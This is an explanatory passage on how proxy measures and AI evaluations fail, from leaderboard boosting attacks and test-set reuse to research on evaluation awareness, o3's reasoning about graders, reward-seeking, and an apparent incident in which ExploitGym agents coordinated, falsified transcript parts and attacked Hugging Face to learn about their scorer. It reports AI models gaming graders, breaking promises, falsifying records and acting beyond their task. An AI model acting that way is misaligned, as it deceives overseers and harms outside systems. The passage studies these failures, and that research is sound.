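Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false questions and a secret answer key. Anyone can submit answers as often as they like and see how many are right. An optimizer could proceed as follows:

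1. Answer "true" to every question. Suppose the score is 53.
2. Change the first answer to "false". If the score rises to 54, the right answer is "false". If it falls to 52, the right answer is "true".
3. Do the same for each of the other questions.

After 101 submissions, the optimizer has the whole answer key and can score 100 without reading any of the questions, but it would do no better than before on a new test.

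Rounding the scores can block this method, but not the slower boosting attack described in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). The attacker submits many random sets of answers, keeps those that score at least half, and takes a majority vote of the kept sets on each question. With 4,000 questions, the kept sets average about 50.6% correct. A vote among 500 of them, which takes about 1,000 submissions, gets roughly 61% of the questions right. After 4,000 submissions, the vote gets about 71% right, although the attacker would still get only half the answers right on new questions.

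The attack works even if each score is wrong by up to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. That is 1.6 percentage points here. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, far too fine to stop the attack.

### Learning which tasks come up

Scores can also reveal what kinds of task an evaluator uses. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this as a game between an evaluator and an AI developer. F tasks matter to society, some more than others. The evaluator knows only some of them, and the developer may know others. The game has three steps:

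1. The evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks.
2. The developer chooses a model.
3. The evaluator draws the tasks and posts the score.

The developer wants a high score. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all F tasks, weighted by their importance.

A fixed, published test can fail here for the same reason as a proxy that omits an attribute. Any model that misses the top score on the published tasks could be so much better at an unpublished task that it is the best model overall. The developer will still choose the top scorer, because the unpublished task doesn't affect the score. The proof shows that every published test that leaves out tasks fails in some possible situation, but not that it fails in all of them.

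Suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a secret collection. The developer will maximize its average score over the tasks it thinks might come up. If the developer suspects the evaluator might test medical advice in Swahili, it has a reason to train for that, even if the evaluator has never thought of it. Random weights required the worker with two tasks to dislike risk. This method doesn't require that of the developer, but it does require the developer to think the evaluator's collection is broader than it is.

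Truong and colleagues prove that the evaluator's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the true importance of the tasks. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. The distance is the share of probability that must move for the two distributions to match.

### Noisy scores or faster leakage

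The developer's beliefs change as it sees more tests. Suppose the evaluator uses k tasks in each round and then reveals them. If the developer starts with correct beliefs about importance and shifts towards the tasks it has seen, the loss after t rounds is at most

4B·kt/(kt + F).

With F = 1,000 and k = 20, this is a sixth of its maximum after 10 rounds and half after 50.

The bound is loose. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula is informative only while kt is less than F/3, which is 16 rounds in this example. A slightly more careful proof replaces the 4 with a 2 and extends this limit to nearly 50 rounds. But the formula assumes that the developer's initial beliefs are as firm as if it had already seen F tasks. If they were only as firm as if it had seen 100, the bound would reach half its maximum after five rounds.

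Using fewer tasks per round slows the leakage but makes the scores noisier. The table assumes that F is 1,000 and that a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points.

| Tasks per round | Standard error of the score | Share of maximum bound after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 points | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 7 points | 17% | 50% |
| 100 | 3 points | 50% | 83% |

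Using four times as many tasks halves the noise, so the bound reaches any given level in a quarter of the time. Keeping the tasks secret after each round would slow the leakage, but some information would still leak through the scores.

### Adding new kinds of task

New questions of the same kind don't solve this problem, because the developer is learning which kinds to expect. The evaluator has to find kinds of task that the test neglects, for example through user complaints, failure reports or audits of what the test covers.

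In the model by Truong and colleagues, the evaluator finds one such gap each round and moves a share ρ of the test's weight towards it. Old observations go out of date, so the developer never has more than about k/ρ useful ones, and the bound levels off at a share k/(k + ρF) of its maximum. With k = 20 and F = 1,000, this share is 17% if the evaluator changes a tenth of the test each round and 67% if it changes a hundredth. The changes also bring the test closer to what matters, so specializing in it does less harm.

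The researchers tested this in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used the answers of 48 AI models to sort the questions by eight underlying skills. They then simulated a developer with a fixed capacity to divide among the skills and an evaluator who at first knew only questions that needed four of them. When the evaluator published its test, the developer neglected the other four skills, however many questions the test contained. When the test was random and secret, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough practice questions came close to the best possible result.

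In a version with 200 rounds, the loss kept growing when the evaluator never changed the test, and it grew faster with more tasks per round. When the evaluator changed 10% or 20% of the test each round, the loss rose and then fell.

The questions are real, but the simulated developer behaves as the theory assumes, so the results are weak evidence of how AI companies would respond. The paper's formula for the best number of tasks per round was only a rough guide. It gave about 10 in one case where the simulation's best value was 3, and about 12 in another where the best value was 34, although in the second case a wide range of values did almost as well.

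Finding new tasks may be the hardest part in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

### Noise and the reuse of test data

When the kind of question is public and only the test examples are secret, a simpler problem is that people may fit their models to the n examples in the test set. Researchers call each request for an average, such as a model's accuracy, a *query*. If people choose all their queries in advance, the number that can be scored accurately grows exponentially with n. But if each query can depend on earlier answers, exact scores are reliable only for a number of queries roughly proportional to n.

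Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, proved that adding independent random noise to every answer raises this number to the order of n². The reason is roughly as follows:

1. Changing one test example moves an average by at most 1/n.
2. Noise with standard deviation s, if s is much larger than 1/n, hides this change in any single answer.
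3. Over m answers, the example's effects can add up to m/n, while the noise adds up to only about s·√m.
4. The example therefore stays hidden as long as m is well below s²n².

If the answers barely depend on any one example, people can't use them to fit a model to the particular examples in the set. With noise s of one percentage point, s²n² is 10,000 queries when the number of examples n is 10,000, and a million when n is 100,000.

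Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, showed that no practical method can do much better in general. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm given n examples can accurately answer every sequence of about n² adaptive queries. If each example has around n² attributes, this limit holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing power. Noise can therefore delay the failure for a long time, but it can't protect against every optimizer indefinitely.

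The attacker in this proof already knows the population that the examples come from, and it uses the answers to work out which examples are in the test set. It then asks about a property for which those examples are unrepresentative. Ordinary users know much less, so a test set may remain reliable for far longer when they use it.

### Giving less feedback

Another approach is to answer fewer questions in detail. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm that lets people work freely on training data and uses the hidden data only to check their results. The algorithm confirms a result if it is about the same on both sets of data, and gives a noisy figure only if the two disagree. It can handle a number of queries exponential in n, as long as people submit overfitted results no more than about n² times.

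Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder, a scoring method for competitions. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is 5 percentage points, the reported score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions the participant makes. The feedback therefore gives participants little information to exploit.

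With k submissions, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

while the boosting attack can make an ordinary leaderboard wrong by an amount of the order of √(k/n). With 4,000 examples, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises the first expression by about 13%. The second grows about 32-fold, although no actual error can exceed 100%. The Ladder avoids the limit that Steinke and Ullman proved because it promises an accurate score only for the best submission so far.

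In a test with 4,000 hidden labels, the boosting attack badly distorted Kaggle's ordinary scores but had only a small effect on the Ladder's. The Ladder also reproduced the ranking of a real Kaggle competition almost exactly, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams.

However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder is open to severe overfitting when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that a participant with several accounts gets more feedback, and that the number of examples needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder would also make a poor training reward, because reinforcement learning relies on the small differences in score that the Ladder hides.

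### Test sets that wore out slowly

In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Larger studies later found much less overfitting than that evidence suggested.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning models on the old test sets for almost ten years. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, which looks like severe overfitting.

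But the models kept nearly the same ranking, and the better ones lost less. On CIFAR-10 the results closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%.

A model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old test set improved from about 79% to 88% on the new one. If the gains had come from fitting the old test images, they should have been smaller on the new images. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they chose the ImageNet photos that labellers most readily matched to a category, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original ImageNet test set. They can't rule out that reusing the old test set inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

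Kaggle competitions offer a cleaner test. Kaggle usually splits its test data at random, shows participants their scores on the public part, and uses the private part to decide the winners. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. The 34 competitions scored by accuracy had up to about 35,000 submissions each. Where there were signs of overfitting, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy, even among the top submissions. The exceptions mostly had splits that weren't properly random or very small test sets, including one public set with only 90 examples. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 examples. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also reports that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

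Large test sets are only part of the explanation. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions had about 249,000 public test examples. If all its submissions had been equally good, with independent errors and a true accuracy of 50%, the best score would have overstated that accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. But if one attacker had made the same number of submissions on a yes-or-no task of this size, a boosting attack would have raised the score of random guesses from 50% to about 58%. The test set stayed reliable partly because participants used their scores to improve their models rather than to reconstruct the answers.

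People may also unintentionally follow something like the Ladder by ignoring small changes in score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) argues that a test set also lasts longer when the models tested on it are similar. Although similarity weakens a panel of judges, it helps here because testing a hundred models that give almost the same answers offers few chances for a lucky result.

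### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no fixed answer key. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these contests and found two ways some developers had an advantage.

The first was private testing. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and developers could choose which scores to publish. This is the optimizer's curse again. If 27 variants are equally good, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that two scores for the same model, 1069 and 1054, were within the margin of error. But choosing the best of many scores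 exploits this noise. If the margin of error is about 20 points at 95% confidence, the best score among 27 equal variants would be about 20 points too high on average.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting developers to, for example, three private variants at a time. The top score among three equally good variants would overstate that variant's quality by only 0.85 standard errors. Arena's rules of April 2026 require a developer to confirm that the model it tests is identical to the one it will release, and to release it within two weeks of the score. These rules prevent developers from advertising a score for a model that nobody can use, but a developer could still test several variants and release the one that scores highest.

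The second advantage was access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena argues that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is a good thing. That is reasonable if visitors' votes are close to the true goal, but less so if visitors reward flattery or confident mistakes. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

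### Why the Kaggle results don't settle the matter

Kaggle's private data can show whether participants fitted their models to particular public examples, but not whether they specialized in the kind of task the competition measures, because both parts of the test contain that kind of task. Likewise, a model that had learned only to please Arena's visitors would do well with new visitors. The studies by Recht and colleagues and Roelofs and colleagues are therefore good evidence that large test sets can survive years of ordinary use, but not evidence against the kind of leakage that Truong and colleagues describe.

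We can also learn little from them about much stronger optimizers. The participants were people who made a limited number of submissions and mostly wanted better models. An automated system can request far more scores and follow any pattern that raises them, even if nobody intended an attack. Developers can reduce this risk by training on other data and using the hidden test only for occasional checks.

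## AI models that infer how they are graded

An AI model can gradually learn a hidden measure from repeated scores, but a capable model may be able to predict much of it before receiving any score. Its training text includes exam guides, published benchmarks, grading scripts and papers on how researchers test AI systems. Reinforcement learning then trains it on many graded tasks. Given a new coding task, the model can guess that a program will run tests on its answer, and roughly what those tests check.

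Keeping a measure secret protects it only if the measure is hard to predict. In the exam on two of ten topics, the quick learner studied all ten because each was equally likely to come up. Now suppose this student knows what examiners tend to ask, and gives two topics an 80% chance each and the other eight 5% each. Each tested topic is worth 50 points, so learning a likely topic gains 40 points on average, while learning one of the others gains only 2.5. Learning a topic takes effort worth 6 points, so the student learns only the two likely ones, just as if the teacher had announced them. Drawing the topics at random would make all ten equally likely again.

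### How well models recognize a test

A model might first infer whether it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

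Models with these scores would still make many mistakes. For example, a model might behave well only when it classifies a conversation as a test, and misclassify 20% of real conversations as tests. If the signal it uses to tell them apart is normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of conversation, a model with a score of 0.89 would miss about 19% of tests, and one with a score of 0.76 would miss about 44%. An evaluator who ran a hundred tests would therefore see the bad behaviour many times.

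The models' ratings may also partly reflect style. In a smaller comparison by Li and colleagues, all six judges rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and the identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers also asked the models directly, and a model that can recognize a test when asked may never check for one during ordinary work.

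Evidence suggests that models distinguish tests from real use without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment. The model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

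### Reasoning about graders during an o3 training run

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is sometimes about grading. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model during a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

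Some of the tests measured alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. On these tests, the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense, which includes thoughts about hidden checks and rewards, rose on both kinds of test.

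Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives seem to matter more. When researchers told the model in another test that a high score would block its deployment, it discussed the test more and more as training went on. This increase didn't occur when they told it that a low score would block deployment.

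The model's guesses about its graders were often wrong. It speculated about hidden tests and monitors that nothing in the task suggested, and used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably. A model can also recognize an alignment test and still misjudge what it rewards, for example by concluding that it should obey a dangerous instruction when it should refuse. Thinking about graders didn't make o3 behave better at this stage. Its rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high in many of the alignment tests.

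OpenAI then gave o3 safety and alignment training before releasing it. The table compares the model at the end of the capabilities stage with the released version on three tests.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that nobody can complete | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| A quiz in which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
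| Pressure to falsify records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell which. The other two rows show that the later training did not reliably remove metagaming.

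Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool, Codex. These figures cover only reasoning that the models wrote down.

### When thinking about the grader is reasonable

Critics of the idea of metagaming object that whether grading is part of a task depends on what the prompt's writer intended, and the model has only the text. Two teachers could set the same essay, one wanting students to think only about its subject and the other wanting them to consider what earns a good mark. A student who wonders which teacher set the essay is already thinking about something outside it.

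In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's examples, a model had to say whether a piece of text was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior", and they counted its answer as wrong. The phrase is vague, because whether a benchmark question is part of such a process depends on who is running the benchmark and why. Working out who wrote the question is therefore a sensible way to answer it, but it also looks like metagaming.

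Some of the reasoning labelled as metagaming may be an ordinary attempt to understand an unclear request, which makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. The trend is less affected, because the tests stayed the same while the model changed. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in 2025 that a solution the evaluator didn't intend undermines a test's validity whether or not the model is at fault.

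A model that reasons at length about its grader might still do what its users want. To find out whether it follows the grader or the users, researchers need cases where the highest-scoring response differs from the one users want.

### Planting opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such cases by changing what a model believes. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. Their method has four steps:

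1. Generate thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals in which the grader rewards one choice and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. The researchers included a second party because in early trials, when they planted only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others agreed. A model that matched the grader's preference might then have been trying to please its users instead.

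Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four tests. They then used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, to study o3 at four points in its capabilities training. As training went on, o3 sided with the grader more strongly. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others. o3's choices changed little when the conflict was between parties other than the grader.

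A further experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

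| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late version followed the grader closely, even when this meant going against OpenAI's leadership. In some cases it acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning and then chose to break the promise.

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before the researchers planted any beliefs. Learning that the grader rewards honesty therefore changed its behavior much more than learning that the grader rewards finishing, which had little effect. Perhaps the model already assumed that graders reward only finished tasks. But the early version became more honest under both beliefs, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two copies is therefore better evidence than either rate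 alone. A second test, about falsifying reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

The method also picked out models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks where tampering with the tests earned a reward. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

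These results are strong evidence that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but they come from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the 87% figure is weak evidence about the model that OpenAI released. Training on the documents might also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

Teaching a model not to cheat may not be enough if later training rewards cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small model to follow five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, and it learned to cheat anyway. Continuing to reward it for following the rules didn't reduce the cheating.

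When developers hide a measure from a reward-seeking model, its behaviour depends on its guess about what the measure is. Announcing a good measure leads the model to behave well wherever it expects that measure to apply.

### The ExploitGym incident

In July 2026, a wrong guess about how they were being graded affected the behaviour of hundreds of AI agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Its creators estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

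METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the secret string for any task without breaking into the target.

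Submitting that string would have earned full marks. But the instructions said only the specified flaw would count, and the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym. They concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the string without using that flaw. According to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented any such check.

The agents' joint projects therefore aimed to get past a check that didn't exist. Some agents tried to replace their targets with easier ones. Others looked for ways to alter the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain small falsified parts, apparently all tests of this technique. Several agents risked failing their tasks, or did fail them, by running experiments that might help the others learn how the scorer worked. One experiment revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

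The search then moved outside OpenAI. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, mostly hoping to learn about the scorer. METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 that joined at the busiest time, and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for around 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't check these classifications in detail, but they fit the messages and reasoning it quotes. Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

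We don't know how the projects would have ended. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine. METR also didn't carefully study what agents submitted when their time ran out, so some may have used the simple cheat after all.

### Deterrence and the value of learning about the scorer

Uncertainty about the scorer discouraged the agents from relying on the simple cheat and made information about the scorer valuable to them. A small calculation shows why these effects occur together.

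Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving its task properly. A simple cheat will pass unless the scorer checks for cheating, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that it does. Honest work then passes 60% of the time and cheating only 30%, so the agent works honestly. But if it could first find out whether the check exists, it would cheat when there was no check and work honestly otherwise. Its chance of passing would rise to

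0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%.

The incentive is much larger when the task is impossible. Honest work then never passes, and the simple cheat passes 30% of the time. An agent that learned how to get past the check could raise this to 100%. METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

Evaluators can remove impossible tasks, or give credit to an agent that correctly reports that a task can't be done. They can also keep the scorer and everything that describes it out of the agent's reach. NIST reports that in earlier tests Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found models looking up benchmark answers online, including on Hugging Face. Blocking access to Hugging Face lowered their performance by about 15%.

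The agents went further than the fish vendors in Chile, who learned from the inspections they received and adjusted their own stalls. The agents pooled what they knew, assigned each other work and investigated the scorer before it had graded most of them. An evaluator who tests many copies of a model at once should expect a discovery by one copy to reach the others if they can communicate.

### What this means for unannounced tests

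An unannounced test measures ordinary behaviour only to the extent that the model can't tell it from ordinary use. Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of the conversations it takes for tests and in 50% of the others. If it recognizes 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, the evaluator will see good behaviour 86% of the time, while users will see it only 59% of the time. The overstatement is

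(0.80 − 0.20) × (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.27.

Making the tests more realistic will shrink this gap because it brings the first bracket closer to zero. Training that makes the model behave the same way whether or not it expects a grader would shrink the second bracket. Running more tests won't shrink the gap.

Evaluators have a big advantage here because they decide what a test looks like. They can build tests from real conversations, for instance by removing the last reply and asking the model under test for a new one. Li and colleagues found that this doesn't hide everything, since ratings still depended on which model had written the original conversation even when they replaced the last nine messages. Conversations with the model under test, or a closely related one, should therefore make better tests. This approach works less well for rare or dangerous situations, which may hardly appear in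 real conversations.

Models' wrong guesses offer little lasting protection. In ExploitGym, a false belief happened to discourage cheating, but a model that falsely believes nobody is watching could do harm. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that handles sensitive data and concludes that the developer probably isn't logging its actions. False beliefs can also be corrected. METR's report is public, so future models may learn from their training text that the check the model feared was missing.

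Evaluators could read a model's reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test, and discount the results when it has. This works only while models write such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model not to express these thoughts may teach it to hide them, so they use the written reasoning, while it is still readable, to check other detection methods.

Comparing copies of a model with opposite beliefs avoids part of the problem, because the model doesn't have to mistake the test for real use, though the planted beliefs must still seem true to it. When Højmark and colleagues studied how models respond to conflicts between graders and users, some models recognized the set-up as a test, and one sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that. Planting the beliefs through training makes this less likely, but the researchers are unsure whether the method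 will still work on models that can notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

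## Replacing a measure after it fails

A capable model may eventually find the flaws in any fixed measure, but developers can replace the measure when it fails. Each version then only has to withstand optimization until the next is ready.

### The five steps of a revision

Revision is a cycle, and each step has its own requirements:

1. *Notice the failure.* Somebody needs evidence of quality from outside the proxy, because the proxy's scores keep rising.
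2. *Diagnose it.* Somebody has to work out what the proxy rewards by mistake.
3. *Collect new judgements.* These have to cover the kinds of answer that the optimized model now gives, and reviewers have to be able to tell the good ones from the bad.
4. *Retrain the proxy.* The new proxy has to correct the fault without losing what the old one got right.
5. *Optimize again.* The model has to drop the habits it learned from the old proxy.

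A wrong diagnosis can waste all the later steps. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early models that recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Collecting more of the same data on harmlessness, the obvious remedy, would not have helped. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but not what an excellent answer looked like. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best answer in future.

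New judgements also have to cover each kind of answer several times, because people's choices are noisy. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) proved in *Sail into the Headwind* that several common training methods can go wrong when a rare, bad answer happens to win a single comparison, even if the model stays close to its starting point. Under the standard model of preferences, a single rater prefers an answer that is one point worse about 27% of the time. A majority of five independent raters would do so about 12% of the time, and a majority of 15 about 3%.

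### How much time a repair has

Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a day, and a fault in its reward model leads it to give seriously harmful advice in one out of 100,000. The repair takes two weeks once somebody notices the fault. The developer considers more than 500 harmful replies intolerable.

| Case | Harmful replies per day | Failure noticed | Repair released | Total harmful replies |
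|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick detection | 10 | Day 10 | Day 24 | 240 |
| Slow detection | 10 | Day 60 | Day 74 | 740 |
| Stronger optimization | 100 | Day 10 | Day 24 | 2,400 |

Revision works only in the first case. In general, it requires that

harm per day × (days to notice + days to repair) < tolerable harm.

The developer can avoid waiting for a repair by going back to an older version as soon as somebody notices the failure. That lowers the totals to 100, 600 and 1,000, but two of the three cases are still intolerable, so noticing the failure quickly is critical. If a single action can do intolerable harm, any repair will come too late.

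Failures that developers catch before release usually do little harm, so developers can tolerate many of them. This is less true of agents that can reach external systems, as the ExploitGym incident showed.

### Weekly updates in 2022

Bai and colleagues trained new reward models and language models about once a week. Their earlier reward models had become less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to having too few comparisons between good answers. In each round, crowdworkers compared answers from the best current models, and the researchers added these comparisons to the old ones before training again. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so they collected data from several versions at once.

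To test whether the improvement came from fresh data or just from more data, Bai and colleagues compared two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only answers from early models, while the other drew equally on early models, best-of-n sampling and the repeatedly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained with the mixed dataset.

Comparing answers also became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices in 74% of comparisons between early answers, 70% between best-of-n answers and 67% between answers from the updated models, where guessing would match 50%. Later comparisons may therefore be less useful for training a reward model, unless reviewers become better at judging good answers or spend longer on them.

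### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether repeated retraining removes the downturn in true quality. They ran four rounds. In each one, a language model with 410 million parameters answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters marked the better answer. The researchers then trained a new proxy with 70 million parameters and optimized the language model against it. They varied what carried over from one round to the next:

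| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling worked best |
| Reward models | Latest only, an ensemble, or one merged model | Little difference with small reward models |
| Language model | The last trained version, a partial return to an earlier one, or a fresh start | A fresh start was most reliable |

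Repeated retraining helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at divergences above about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive when the language model started afresh each round, even if the reward model used only the latest data. Since that reward model was trained on no more data than the first one, the latest comparisons must have helped because they were new, as Bai and colleagues also found.

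But the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four, regardless of what was carried over between rounds. Retraining extended the range in which the proxy was reliable, but in every round the mismatch between proxy and gold scores grew again once the language model had moved well beyond the answers in the data.

Models that had already exploited a proxy were hard to repair. When each round continued from the language model trained in the previous one, the average gold score in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero. Starting over avoids this problem but also discards anything useful the model has learned.

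The experiment was easier than real revision in one respect: the gold model that supplied the labels also defined true quality, so the simulated reviewer had no blind spots. But the models were very small and the pooled data contained only 4,000 comparisons, so larger models and datasets might leave less over-optimization.

### How much data each nat requires

The theory from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough price for stronger optimization. Let M be the number of comparisons and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data can then support a divergence of about

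K = log(pM)

nats. With less optimization, the developer misses possible gains. With more, the developer risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Nobody knows p in practice, but the formula implies that each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, whatever p is. A developer who starts with 300,000 comparisons would need:

| Extra divergence | Total comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 1 nat | 820,000 |
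| 2 nats | 2.2 million |
| 5 nats | 45 million |
| 10 nats | 6.6 billion |

The number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to the number of best-of-n candidates. This favours the optimizer, because comparisons require reliable judgements and generating candidates takes only computation.

The table may be too optimistic because it uses the paper's upper limit on what any method can achieve. The method that the researchers prove will work supports only about log(p√(2M)) nats, so each extra nat requires about 7.4 times as many comparisons. Their experiments also tested how high the gold score can rise with more data, not whether it peaks at the predicted divergence.

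The theory assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing which are good. When developers revise a measure, they instead compare answers from the latest model. Bai and colleagues' results with equal-sized datasets suggest that these comparisons are more useful, but Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work. The table is therefore a better guide to how many comparisons developers need in one large dataset than to how many they need for repeated revision.

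### Patches and the nearest fault left open

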